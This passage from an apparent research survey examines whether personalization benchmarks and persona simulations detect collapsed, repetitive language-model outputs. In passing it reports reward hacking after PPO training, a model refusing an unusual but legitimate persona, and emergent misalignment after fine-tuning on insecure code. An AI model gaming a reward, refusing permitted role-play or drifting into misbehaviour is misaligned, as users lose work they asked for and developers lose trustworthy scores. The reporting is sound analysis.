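The simplest simulated users follow a few fixed rules. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) built eight users from three pairs of opposite preferences. Each user wants answers that are understandable to an elementary school student or only to a PhD student, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers on one preference at a time, and the researchers trained a separate model for each preference. To serve a user, they averaged the weights of the three models that matched the user's preferences. Both the method and the dataset are called P-SOUPS.

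In the evaluation, each method produced one answer for each of 50 prompts and eight users. GPT-4 or a crowdworker then compared two methods' answers on each of the user's three preferences, and the method that was better on more of them won. The win rate is the share of comparisons a method won, excluding ties.

One method, the original model with no information about preferences, gave all eight users the same answer. Its average win rate against the other methods was still 44% when GPT-4 judged and 42% when people judged, compared with the highest averages of 55% and 59%. Giving every user the same answer therefore lowered this score by less than one might expect.

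PersonalLLM has users with less obvious tastes. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, took ten existing reward models, which disagree about which of several good answers is best, and defined each user as a weighted mix of them:

user's score = w₁ × score from reward model 1 + … + w₁₀ × score from reward model 10

Each user's weights are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to 1. One parameter controls how much users differ. When it is very small, nearly every user's preferences closely match one of the ten reward models, and when it is large, all users have similar tastes.

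The dataset contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight replies from different language models. Among 1,000 simulated users, the most popular reply won a majority of the votes on only about half of the prompts. When the researchers gave a single reward model descriptions of 500 personas, one reply won a majority on close to 90%. These figures measure how much the users' tastes differ. To test a personalized model, Zollo and colleagues gave each of 1,000 new users one prompt and generated one reply. They reported the users' scores for these replies and how often the replies beat GPT-4o's.

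*PAFO* (2026), a method for training personalized reward models, still uses this design, with 20 samples for each of 100 simulated users. These samples are preference data for the reward model, so they do not show how a language model's answers to one prompt vary.

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) represents each user as a written profile. It started from individual US census records, added personality traits, values and habits, and used GPT-4 to remove inconsistent profiles, which left 1,586 personas. The prompts are 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 judged controversial. For each pairing of a persona and a prompt, GPT-4 first answered without seeing the profile and then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the preferred one. When GPT-4 later played the persona and chose between the two answers, it chose the rewritten one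 96% of the time.

Castricato and colleagues rejected the usual method of sampling several answers from one model and having the user rank them, partly because strong models may give answers with too little variety. Their dataset therefore works around low within-user diversity instead of measuring it.

They also had 80 people play 20 of the personas, and GPT-4's choices mostly agreed well with theirs. This shows that people and GPT-4 read a profile in similar ways, but not that a real person who fits the profile would make the same choices.

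### Pairs with one right answer

*Personalized RewardBench* contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Every question comes with a rubric, a list of points the user wants the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the rubric and one that deliberately avoids it. Human annotators scored the answers on how well they met the rubric, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those written to follow it and about 1.5 to those written to avoid it.

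The metric is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge, at 72–76% depending on the subject area. Its accuracy rose to 98–99% when it received the rubric, so a judge that knows what the user wants can easily tell the chosen answer from the rejected one.

Even judges with no information about the user scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the accuracy has nothing to do with personalization. Almost everyone wants some of what the rubric rewards, such as practical advice, according to the benchmark's paper. The chosen answers were also somewhat better in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.9–5.0 compared with 4.3–4.6 for the rejected ones.

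For Ana, who likes spicy vegetarian food, a pair of this kind might be lentil curry and steak, but never lentil curry and chilli tofu, because both would satisfy her rubric. PERSONA has the same gap because it always pairs a personalized answer with a generic one. In either dataset, a reward model can rank every pair correctly even if it can't identify when two different answers would both satisfy a user.

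| Benchmark | Users | Main metric | Answers generated per user and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 8 combinations of three preferences | Win rate against other methods | 1 |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 mixes of ten reward models | User's score and win rate against GPT-4o | 1 |
| PERSONA | 1,586 written profiles | Share of answers that a judge accepts as personalized | 1, or up to 16 in an additional test |
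| *Personalized RewardBench* | 2,830 users with rubrics | Pairwise accuracy | None, as the two answers are already written |

### Counting successes in sixteen attempts

PERSONA's additional test is the only one in the table that scores multiple answers to the same prompt. It uses pass@k, which counts a persona-prompt pair as a success if at least one of k answers passes. Castricato and colleagues tested values of k up to 16.

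Checking whether at least one of 16 attempts passes does not measure variety directly. A model that gives Ana the same acceptable answer 16 times passes, and so does a model that gives her 16 different ones. But the change in pass rate from one attempt to 16 can reveal some collapse. Suppose 10% of single answers pass. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, 81% of cases will have at least one success in 16 attempts. If the model always repeats its first answer, the figure will stay at 10%.

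Castricato and colleagues used the test to compare models for practical use and did not report it as a measure of diversity. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were among the worst models, and Llama 3 70B did better than every OpenAI model in the test. Low variety could have contributed to the GPT models' poor results, but so could a lower chance of success on each attempt. Separating the two would require results for one attempt and for 16. Even then, the comparison would give no information about cases in which every answer passes, which are the cases where a user could have had several good options.

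### How much the users disagree

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods of learning individual preferences on three datasets: P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and TL;DR, in which real people compared summaries of Reddit posts. They first measured how often users disagreed about which of two answers was better.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
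| Users | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| At least one user disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| At least 30% of users disagree with the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Each user's agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Consistency of each user | Perfect | Perfect | Unknown |

The user counts differ from those in the original papers because Dong and colleagues built their own versions of the two synthetic datasets. The users in P-SOUPS disagree about everything because its creators gave them opposite preferences.

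PersonalLLM's users are far more divided than the people in TL;DR by the measure that gives 87%, but less divided by the measure in the next row, which gives 16%. With eight users, one dissenter is enough for a comparison to count toward the 87%, while at least three must dissent for it to count toward the 16%. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and so alone produced disagreement in about 67% of the comparisons. A model could usually satisfy nearly all of these users with the same answer.

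The synthetic users are perfectly consistent because a fixed formula or a stored label always gives the same result for the same pair of answers. Dong and colleagues estimate that real people's consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, and note that people are less consistent when two answers are nearly equal.

That inconsistency indicates how strongly a person prefers one answer, which is information the synthetic data lacks. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such comparisons, a person chooses answer A over answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the person's reward for each answer and σ is the same function as in the PRISM-X loss. If Ana's reward is 1.0 for lentil curry and 0.9 for chickpea stew, she chooses the curry about 52% of the time. After many repeats, a researcher could see that she likes them almost equally. A synthetic user with the same rewards chooses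 the curry every time. As with the individual model in PRISM-X, training on these choices could turn a near tie into a strong preference.

### Which methods learned the preferences best

Dong and colleagues scored all eight methods on how accurately they predicted each user's choices. A reward model with an embedding for each user did best on every dataset. It was trained with the same combination of a real and a generic user as the individual model in PRISM-X, and was up to 6% more accurate than the second-best method, training a separate reward model for each user. The gap between methods reached 36% on P-SOUPS, where users disagree most, while most methods did about equally well on TL;DR. A 7-billion-parameter model that was shown three of the user's past choices had an accuracy close to guessing on all three datasets.

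Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on tests of safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. Training on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM made it better at predicting those choices but up to 20% worse on the safety and reasoning tests. Training on TL;DR changed it little. The tests measure whether a reward model gives higher scores to safe and correct answers. A language model trained with such a reward model might give worse answers, but the study did not test this.

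It also could not show whether personalization makes answers repetitive. All eight methods predict which of two existing answers a user prefers, and the researchers did not generate any answers for users.

### From a reward to a policy

How often a user gets each answer depends on how strongly training pushes the language model toward high scores. The usual RLHF objective combines the reward with the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference policy π₀:

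objective = average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, π₀) is the average of log [π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y drawn from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the diversity measure called beta.

The best policy for one user and one prompt has a simple form, which Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, uses to define each user's policy:

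π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the user's reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β × log [π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β × log Z

Putting this into the objective, the two terms that contain π₀ cancel, leaving:

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

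The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term subtracts a divergence that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* gives the highest possible value.

For any two answers, Z cancels too:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives Ana lentil curry or chickpea stew with equal probability, and her rewards are again 1.0 and 0.9.

| β | Chance of curry | Chance of stew | Effective number of dishes | Average reward | Is curry ranked first? |
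|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 2.00 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 1.79 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

With β at 0.01, Ana would get the stew about once in 22,000 requests, although she likes it almost as much as the curry. The reward model is the same in all three rows, so its pairwise accuracy is also the same. Some researchers instead compute accuracy from the trained policy, by checking whether training raised the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the other answer. That accuracy would also be the same in all three rows, since the curry comes first in each.

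Pairwise accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. Multiplying all of Ana's rewards by ten leaves every ranking unchanged but has the same effect on her policy as dividing β by ten. Two reward models could therefore have the same benchmark accuracy even if, after identical training, one produces a policy that alternates between dishes and the other produces a policy that always suggests curry.

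If Ben has the opposite rewards, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 also raises between-user diversity from 1.12 to 2. Collapse raised it too in the earlier example where Ana's and Ben's dishes overlapped.

These results assume ideal training. Actual training may stop before it reaches the best policy, so a developer cannot use β alone to predict how varied a model's answers will be and has to sample them.

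### Win rates, average rewards and reference texts

Benchmarks that score generated answers have a different problem, because the average score never falls when a model replaces varied answers with the highest-scoring one. In the table above, Ana's average reward rises from 0.95 to 1.00 as her second option disappears. This would count as an improvement under PersonalLLM's reward metric.

A win rate can stay the same or even rise when a model's outputs become less diverse. If GPT-4o's dinner idea has a reward of 0.8, Ana prefers both the curry and the stew to it. A model that alternates between the two dishes would beat GPT-4o every time, and so would a model that always suggests curry.

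In a direct comparison, the collapsed model can beat the varied one, as it could have in PRISM-X. The two models tie when both suggest curry, and the varied model narrowly loses when it suggests stew. The P-SOUPS formula excludes ties, so the collapsed model would have a win rate of 100%, provided the judge detected the small difference.

Other single-answer tests share the problem. Some tasks in LaMP, an earlier collection of personalization tasks, require a model to write a headline or an email subject line, which is scored by its overlap with what the user wrote. Because there is only one reference text, a good headline with different words receives little credit. PersonaFeedback has models choose the better of two prepared answers for a described person, so it tests ranking. In PersonaLens, simulated users hold whole conversations with an assistant, but each reply responds to a new message,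 as in PRISM-X, and a judge then rates the conversation. A model with one fixed reply for every user and message could do well on all three if the reply was good.

Some theoretical work also defines success by a single answer. Kang evaluates a personalized model by the reward of its top-ranked answer for each user and treats the remaining randomness in the policy as separate from learning. The proofs assume that every user has one answer that beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This is reasonable for studying how fast a system can learn each user's favorite, but it excludes someone who likes four dishes equally. The "user diversity" in the paper's title refers to differences between users' preferences, which help the system learn, and not to variety in the system's answers.

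### Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning

Besides ranking pairs, *Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models with higher pairwise accuracy lead to better answers. It uses six reward models to improve the answers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and has a larger model grade the results against each user's rubric.

In the first test, the small model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model selected the one it scored highest (best-of-n with n = 16). The larger model graded only the selected answer, so the test did not measure how much the 16 answers differed. Even if it had, those differences would have come from the small model, which was the same for all six reward models.

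Best-of-n selection can itself remove variety. If the small model suggests curry or stew with equal probability, Ana gets the stew only when all 16 attempts are stew, which happens once in 65,536 times. Unlike in the KL formula, the size of the reward gap doesn't matter, so a stew with a reward of 0.999 would be selected as rarely as one with a reward of 0. With hundreds of possible dishes, the selected ones would vary more but still come mostly from the top of her ranking.

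In the second test, the researchers trained the small model with each reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, and set the KL penalty to zero. Without that penalty, any policy that gives only top-scoring answers is optimal, so the objective does not preserve a good answer that scores lower. PPO training may still leave some variety in practice, but the evaluation used one answer per question and could not measure how much.

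| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 66–75% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 49–59% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork 1B | 62–71% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 61–70% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork 8B | 67–72% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63–67% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

Before PPO, the small model scored 0.136 on average. PPO with two of the reward models lowered its score, possibly because it learned to produce text that the reward models scored highly but that did not meet the rubric. Repeated samples would have shown whether these policies had also narrowed to a few stock answers.

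The paper concludes that its benchmark predicts the quality of the resulting answers better than two earlier ones do. The benchmark's rank correlation with answer quality was higher, but only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The least accurate reward model, InternLM2 1.8B, came second in both tests. Pairwise accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of even answer quality.

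### Eight users and the same three questions

Some collapse is easy to find by comparing users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that know nothing about a new user and can ask five questions before answering. The questions are about how to present the answer, such as how much detail the user wants. One assistant was trained by reinforcement learning, with a single reward at the end for how well its answer suited the simulated user.

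For one medical problem, this assistant's first three questions to each of eight users were about hands-on verification steps, storytelling and error prevention, in that order. One user was an instrument maker who wanted symptoms grouped into patterns, another was a teacher who wanted visual aids, and a third was a researcher who wanted rigor and citations. Only the question about error prevention matched a listed preference, and only for one user.

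The assistant had no information yet when it asked the identical first question, so that repetition is not a fault. Identical later questions are a fault only if the users' replies gave a reason to ask something else. Bose and colleagues therefore also measured adaptivity, which is how often the next question differed when two users had the same conversation so far but answered the latest question differently. The assistant trained by reinforcement learning asked different next questions in 21–28% of these cases on three sets of problems and in none on the fourth, which consisted of competition mathematics.

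The assistant nevertheless got its best score for suiting the user on those mathematics problems. It scored 76% on a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Using the population's average preferences, without asking any questions, scored 74%. The score for suiting the user would, on its own, have given little sign that the assistant was asking everyone the same questions.

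Bose and colleagues attribute the failure to the single reward at the end, which does not show which questions were useful. Their system separately learns which preferences tend to go together, for example that people who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions. It changed its next question in 39–62% of cases and scored 77–87% on the scale for fit.

Randomness inflates adaptivity, as it does other measures of differences between users. With 14 questions left to choose from, an assistant that picked one at random would ask two users different questions 93% of the time. A fair comparison would also count how often the next question changes when two users give the same reply. Adapting the questions was also not the main source of the improvement. When Bose and colleagues' system chose questions at random but still used what it had learned about preferences, its answers scored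 only 0.01 points lower on a five-point scale.

The collapse was visible here because every user got the same sequence. If each kind of user had gotten a different fixed sequence, the collapse would have gone unnoticed. That might be fine for questions, since a user needs to state a preference only once.

### The case for testing fit

These benchmarks could be defended on the grounds that they are meant to test whether an answer suits a particular user, and that a benchmark need not measure everything. Zollo and colleagues describe PersonalLLM as a simulation for developing methods and do not claim that its users closely resemble people. Fit also has to come first in some sense, since variety among unsuitable answers is useless.

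General rankings may also be a poor guide to individual users' preferences. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the one for all users. With one common ranking method, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation near or below zero. With another, the average was 0.43. The large difference between methods suggests that some of the disagreement between individual and general rankings is noise, which is hard to avoid when each user has made few comparisons. But even with a correlation of 0.43, individual tastes could differ considerably from the general ranking.

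The reply is convincing as a defense of what the scores measure. If a reward model fails to predict that Ana would prefer curry to steak, developers need to know, and pairwise accuracy is a good way to find out. The reply is less convincing when developers use the scores to choose between models, because some of these scores are higher for models with less varied output. Jang and colleagues, for example, saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the highest average reward on the evaluation prompts. If two versions predicted Ana's tastes equally well, this rule would select the one that always suggested her first choice.

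Zollo and colleagues warn that personalization could narrow the range of information a person sees by repeating the user's existing opinions. A model that repeats one good answer also narrows that range, and a higher score for fit does not rule out either problem.

Scoring more than one answer is relatively inexpensive when the users are simulated. PRISK, a benchmark covered later, uses repeated sampling. PersonalLLM's simulated users can score any new reply, so a researcher could generate ten replies for each user and prompt, then count how many different replies score nearly as well as the best one. The ten reward models have different scales, so the researcher would have to decide how close to the best a score must be, but wouldn't need to collect more human judgments.

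## Whether simulated personas answer differently from one another

The simulated users in the benchmarks above mostly judged existing answers. Researchers also ask a model to respond as a described person, for example to fill in a survey or test an app, sometimes with hundreds of different descriptions. The description has the same role as the user information in a user-conditioned policy. If a model gives the same answers when simulating very different personas, its outputs have collapsed across users.

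*The Chameleon's Limit* tested whether simulated personas answer differently from one another in eight models, most of them open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its personas combine 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation, social class, politics, hobbies and medical history, and a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. The researchers sampled 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but possible combinations, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant.

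For each of the remaining 1,144 personas, the models filled in the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire with 44 statements to rate from 1 to 5. They also rated 131 moral dilemmas on another five-point scale and wrote three self-introductions. Only the questionnaire had human answers for comparison, from 2,058 people in the United States.

### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

We can treat a persona's 44 ratings as a point in 44-dimensional space, where similar sets of answers lie close together. *The Chameleon's Limit* measures three properties of the resulting cloud of points.

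Coverage is how much of the human range the personas reach. Around each real person, draw a sphere just large enough to reach that person's k-th nearest neighbor among the other people. Then:

coverage = number of people whose sphere contains a persona / number of people

Uniformity is how evenly the personas spread over the region they occupy. The Hopkins statistic H compares two sums of distances. For the first, the researchers pick random locations in that region and measure the distance from each to the nearest persona. For the second, they pick the same number of personas and measure the distance from each to the nearest other persona.

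H = first sum / (first sum + second sum)

H is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points. It approaches 1 when personas form tight clusters, because most random locations are then far from any persona, and it approaches 0 when they form a regular grid.

Complexity is the number of directions in which answers vary around a given point, called the local dimensionality. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbor, then:

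dimensionality = 1 / average of log(r_k / rᵢ), for i from 1 to k − 1

When neighbors are evenly spread, the average in this formula is about 1 on a line, 1/2 on a flat surface and 1/3 in a solid, so the formula gives 1, 2 and 3.

Each measure misses something. If a questionnaire had only two questions, each person would be a point on a plane, and the real people would be spread over one region of it. Personas placed along a winding curve that passes near every real person would have high coverage, although they vary only along that curve. Personas scattered at random in one small part of the region would have an H of about 0.5, because H considers only the area they occupy. Personas scattered over a neighboring region with no real people in it would have the right dimensionality but no coverage.

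### Eight models against real people

| | Coverage | H | Dimensionality | Effective number of ratings per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 |
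| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

The last column is the effective number based on the Gini–Simpson index, averaged over the 44 statements. It can be at most 5.

Qwen3-4B came closest to people on coverage, but its answers varied in only about half as many directions as people's did. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, did worse on every measure. It gave a rating of 3 in 83.7% of its answers, and its H of 0.91 means that a random location was about ten times as far from the nearest persona as personas were from each other. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and dimensionality slowly, and both stayed far below the human values.

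Human coverage is 1.00 by construction, because it compares the people with themselves. A new sample of 1,144 people from the same population would score lower, about 0.89 if k is 5. Qwen3-4B's coverage may therefore be closer to the human level than it looks.

The reference group, which is American, also differs from the personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* argues that this makes its results conservative, since the responses of people from many countries would be harder to cover. But the personas are artificial combinations of attributes, and the frequencies of these combinations may not match those in any real population. Even a model that played every persona perfectly might therefore not match the distribution of human responses.

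The low dimensionality is harder to explain this way, because combining attributes freely should produce more kinds of people. The models may have relied mainly on the levels of five personality traits in the description. Three levels for each trait give only 243 combinations, so the personas would cluster and vary in few directions, as they did for seven of the eight models. The researchers did not test this explanation.

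The study did not include the largest commercial models. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) did, using 471 personas, and found that their answers to personality questionnaires came fairly close to the human distribution. Results were very different on two tests of cognitive reflection, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got full marks on both tests, even those whose descriptions called for little reflection.

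Choices can collapse too. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), many simulated characters each chose one option in a scenario. The pooled choices collapsed in 85% of cases, and in a question about food preferences, about 96% of the characters chose the same option.

### Random answers can look like a varied population

MiniMax-M2-Her's coverage of 0.06 shows that its answers were mostly unlike those of any real person. Without the coverage measure, it would look like the best model, because it has a higher dimensionality than real people and an H of exactly 0.5. Random ratings would produce much the same pattern, with all five options in use, no clusters, many dimensions and few points near real people. The questionnaire results contain only one rating per persona for each statement, so they cannot show how much of the variety was random.

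The same doubt applies to the moral dilemmas. CoSER-Llama-8B, which was the most collapsed model on the personality task by every measure except coverage, had the highest dimensionality on this task (45.3), and its effective number of ratings was 4.27. Qwen3-4B had the lowest values, 15.1 and 1.20, and gave the same rating under all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. *The Chameleon's Limit* describes CoSER-Llama-8B as diverse here, but a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings. The ratings may have been largely noise, or the models may have followed the prompt's instruction to judge as an impartial observer.

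The three questionnaire metrics (coverage, uniformity and complexity) measure variety across personas, so they would not reveal collapse within a single persona. If a model had one fixed set of ratings for each persona, and these sets matched the answers of 1,144 real people, it would do well on all three metrics even though each persona repeated the same answers every time.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, measured both kinds of variety. They used an earlier experiment in which people chose the color they most associated with each of 199 words, and then did so again in a second round. One person's two choices were usually closer together than two different people's choices, which shows that people had stable differences. For each model, Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people and sampled two colors per word from each. Their measure is the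 gap between the two kinds of distance:

heterogeneity = average of |distance within a person − distance between people| / √2

The human value was 15.82, and no model reached it. Some simulated people had a demographic description, while others had an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, either intact or with its words scrambled. Both kinds of sentence increased variety more than the descriptions did. A rise in variety after adding a persona is therefore weak evidence that the model used the persona's content. These models had 7 billion parameters and are old by current standards, but comparing personas with unrelated text is still a useful control.

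### Following a persona and resembling a population

*The Chameleon's Limit* also measured fidelity, the rank correlation between a persona's assigned trait levels and its questionnaire scores. Fidelity was above 0.9 for five models, so a persona described as highly extraverted nearly always scored higher on extraversion than one described as introverted.

The same five models exaggerated the difference between the high and low groups. Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group, ranged from 7.7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 13.7 for Qwen3-32B. The paper cites values of 0.1 to 0.5 for differences between ordinary groups of people and notes that psychologists call a value of 2 "huge".

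That comparison is too strict, because the personas were high or low on the trait by design. A fairer one would sort real people by their trait scores and compare the top and bottom thirds, which differ by a d of about 4.1 if the scores follow a bell curve. All five models still exceed this by a wide margin. A model can combine high fidelity with low within-group diversity by giving every extraverted persona nearly the top score and every introverted one nearly the bottom score, whereas real extraverts differ from each other.

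Lower fidelity did not make a population more realistic. MiniMax-M2-Her had a fidelity of 0.41, a d of only 1.1, and the lowest coverage.

Training models to play characters made the populations narrower. Further training on characters from literature, which turned Llama-3.1-8B into CoSER-Llama-8B, reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, the effective number of ratings from 3.36 to 1.36, and fidelity from 0.92 to 0.80. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B similar training to make CoSER-Qwen-32B, and coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56. They used this model to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. HER-32B had higher dimensionality (6.8 compared with 4.6) but lower coverage (0.38). Reinforcement learning may therefore have added variety that took the answers further from those of real people.

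All the starting models had already been through ordinary post-training, so these comparisons don't show how much of the collapse came from it. Turning off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning did not change its coverage.

### Three introductions from each persona

Self-introduction is the only task in *The Chameleon's Limit* in which each persona answered more than once. The average ICC, the share of variance due to stable differences between personas, ranged from about 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her to 0.51 for Qwen3-4B. The other six models had values from 0.22 to 0.41. In every model except Qwen3-4B, most of the variation was among introductions by the same persona.

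These figures cover seven features of style: length, two measures of vocabulary, and the rates of hedging, first-person pronouns, positive words and negative words. Two introductions that describe different lives can still match on all seven.

A model can have a high ICC even if its personas don't come across as individuals. Only 57% of Qwen3-4B's opening sentences were distinct, and 13.6% were identical once the researchers replaced names and numbers with placeholders. Its personas differed consistently but followed a common template. MiniMax-M2-Her had the most varied openings and often wrote stage directions and dialogue instead of an introduction.

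Models' introductions also left out many of the persona's attributes. On average, 89% of introductions mentioned gender and 86% mentioned country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. These figures come from keyword counts, which would miss class conveyed through a job or neighborhood. Still, if a model's introductions convey little about class, personas that differ mainly in class will sound alike.

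Occasionally a model refused to play its assigned persona. One HER-32B response rejected a persona as contradictory, partly on the grounds that high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not suit an accountant. If a model refuses unusual personas, people like them will be missing from the simulated population.

### When low variation counts as success

*Stable Personas* treats variation between repeated answers as a fault. It used descriptions of characters with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), plus a fourth condition with no description. Seven models played each character 50 times with each of three wordings of the description. Each time, the model wrote about a typical workday and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then rated the workday account without seeing the description.

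The choice of character explained 92.3% of the variance in questionnaire scores and 89.5% of the variance in the ratings. The average questionnaire score was 1.2 (SD 1.5) for the low character, 18.5 (SD 4.0) for the moderate one and 29.0 (SD 2.6) for the high one. The researchers conclude that models can keep a persona stable, which they consider a requirement for social simulations.

If the 50 runs represent 50 conversations with one person, similar scores are reasonable, since a person's ADHD should not change between conversations. But a description of moderate ADHD fits many people, and if a researcher uses the runs as 50 different respondents, the same similarity means too little within-group diversity. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for the moderate character had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, which would be implausibly low for a group of real people.

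A stable score is also weak evidence that the workday accounts were repetitive, because fifty different stories could all show moderate ADHD. To check for repetition, the researchers would have had to compare the events in the stories.

In a second experiment, the models talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns. Their self-reported questionnaire scores hardly changed, but raters saw less and less ADHD in the dialogue of the character assigned a high level of it. The average rating fell from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 at the end. Ratings may have fallen partly because the conversation moved on to topics where ADHD is less visible.

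### More variation after harmful training

An increase in variation can be a symptom of damage. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned language models on insecure code. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples like this can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The controls were the same models fine-tuned on secure code.

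They used a crossed design. Four models answered the 30 items of a moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per item, which gave 30,000 ratings for each version of a model. Two measures summarize the ratings:

S = standard deviation of the personas' average ratings on an item, averaged over items

R = 1 / average standard deviation of one persona's repeated ratings on an item

S measures between-user diversity, treating each persona as a user. R is high when a persona gives similar answers to the same item each time, so it falls as within-user diversity rises. Because each item is repeated ten times, sampling noise adds only a little to S.

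| Average change from the original model | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| R, four models, moral questionnaire | −75% | −60% |
| S, GPT-4o, Big Five Inventory | +88% | +1% |
| R, GPT-4o, Big Five Inventory | −77% | −57% |

After training on insecure code, S on the moral questionnaire rose by 70% on average. R fell by 75%, which means that the standard deviation of repeated answers quadrupled. Answers therefore varied more both between personas and within each one, so the damaged models would count as an improvement if the goal were simply to maximize variety.

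The individual ratings show why they were not. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19% of the time before training on insecure code and 73% of the time afterward, compared with 48% after training on secure code. If two personas who used to answer 2 and 3 now answer 0 and 5, S becomes five times as large, although the model has learned nothing about either of them. When repeated answers differed, they usually differed by one point after training on secure code, but more often by two or more after training on insecure code. On a six-point scale, a difference of two or more can turn agreement into disagreement.

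The models had not simply lost their general abilities. None had a statistically detectable drop on MMLU, and GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table and return them in the required format without error. But most of the fall in R also occurred with secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning explains much of the instability. Insecure code lowered R by an average of about 15 more percentage points.

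Costa and Vicente used a temperature of 0.1, which hides much of the variation that users would get at normal settings. If a model gives one rating a probability of 60% and another 40%, it will choose the first about 98% of the time at this temperature. A high R is therefore partly due to the low temperature. A model that collapsed to one answer per persona would have the best possible R, because its repeated ratings would never differ.

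R rewards consistency, which makes sense for a moral questionnaire because a person who strongly agrees that children should respect authority shouldn't disagree a minute later. For dinner ideas, R would penalize a model for suggesting chilli tofu to Ana after suggesting lentil curry. *Stable Personas* and Costa and Vicente both use tasks where consistency is reasonable, but their preference for it doesn't carry over to requests with several good answers.

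### Whether more detailed personas add variety

Many developers use personas to make synthetic training data more varied, assuming that a more detailed description leads to more distinctive text. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested this assumption with 100 creative writing prompts and 100 personas. They made a short version of each persona by keeping only its first clause, so a PR manager with knowledge of strategy and press releases became "a PR manager".

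The table gives results for answers with a length limit, because length affects the metrics. The compression ratio measures how much a file-compression program can shrink the text, so a lower value means less repetition. Phrase diversity is based on the share of distinct word sequences, and a higher value means more variety.

| | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, compression ratio | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
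| DeepSeek-V3, compression ratio | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
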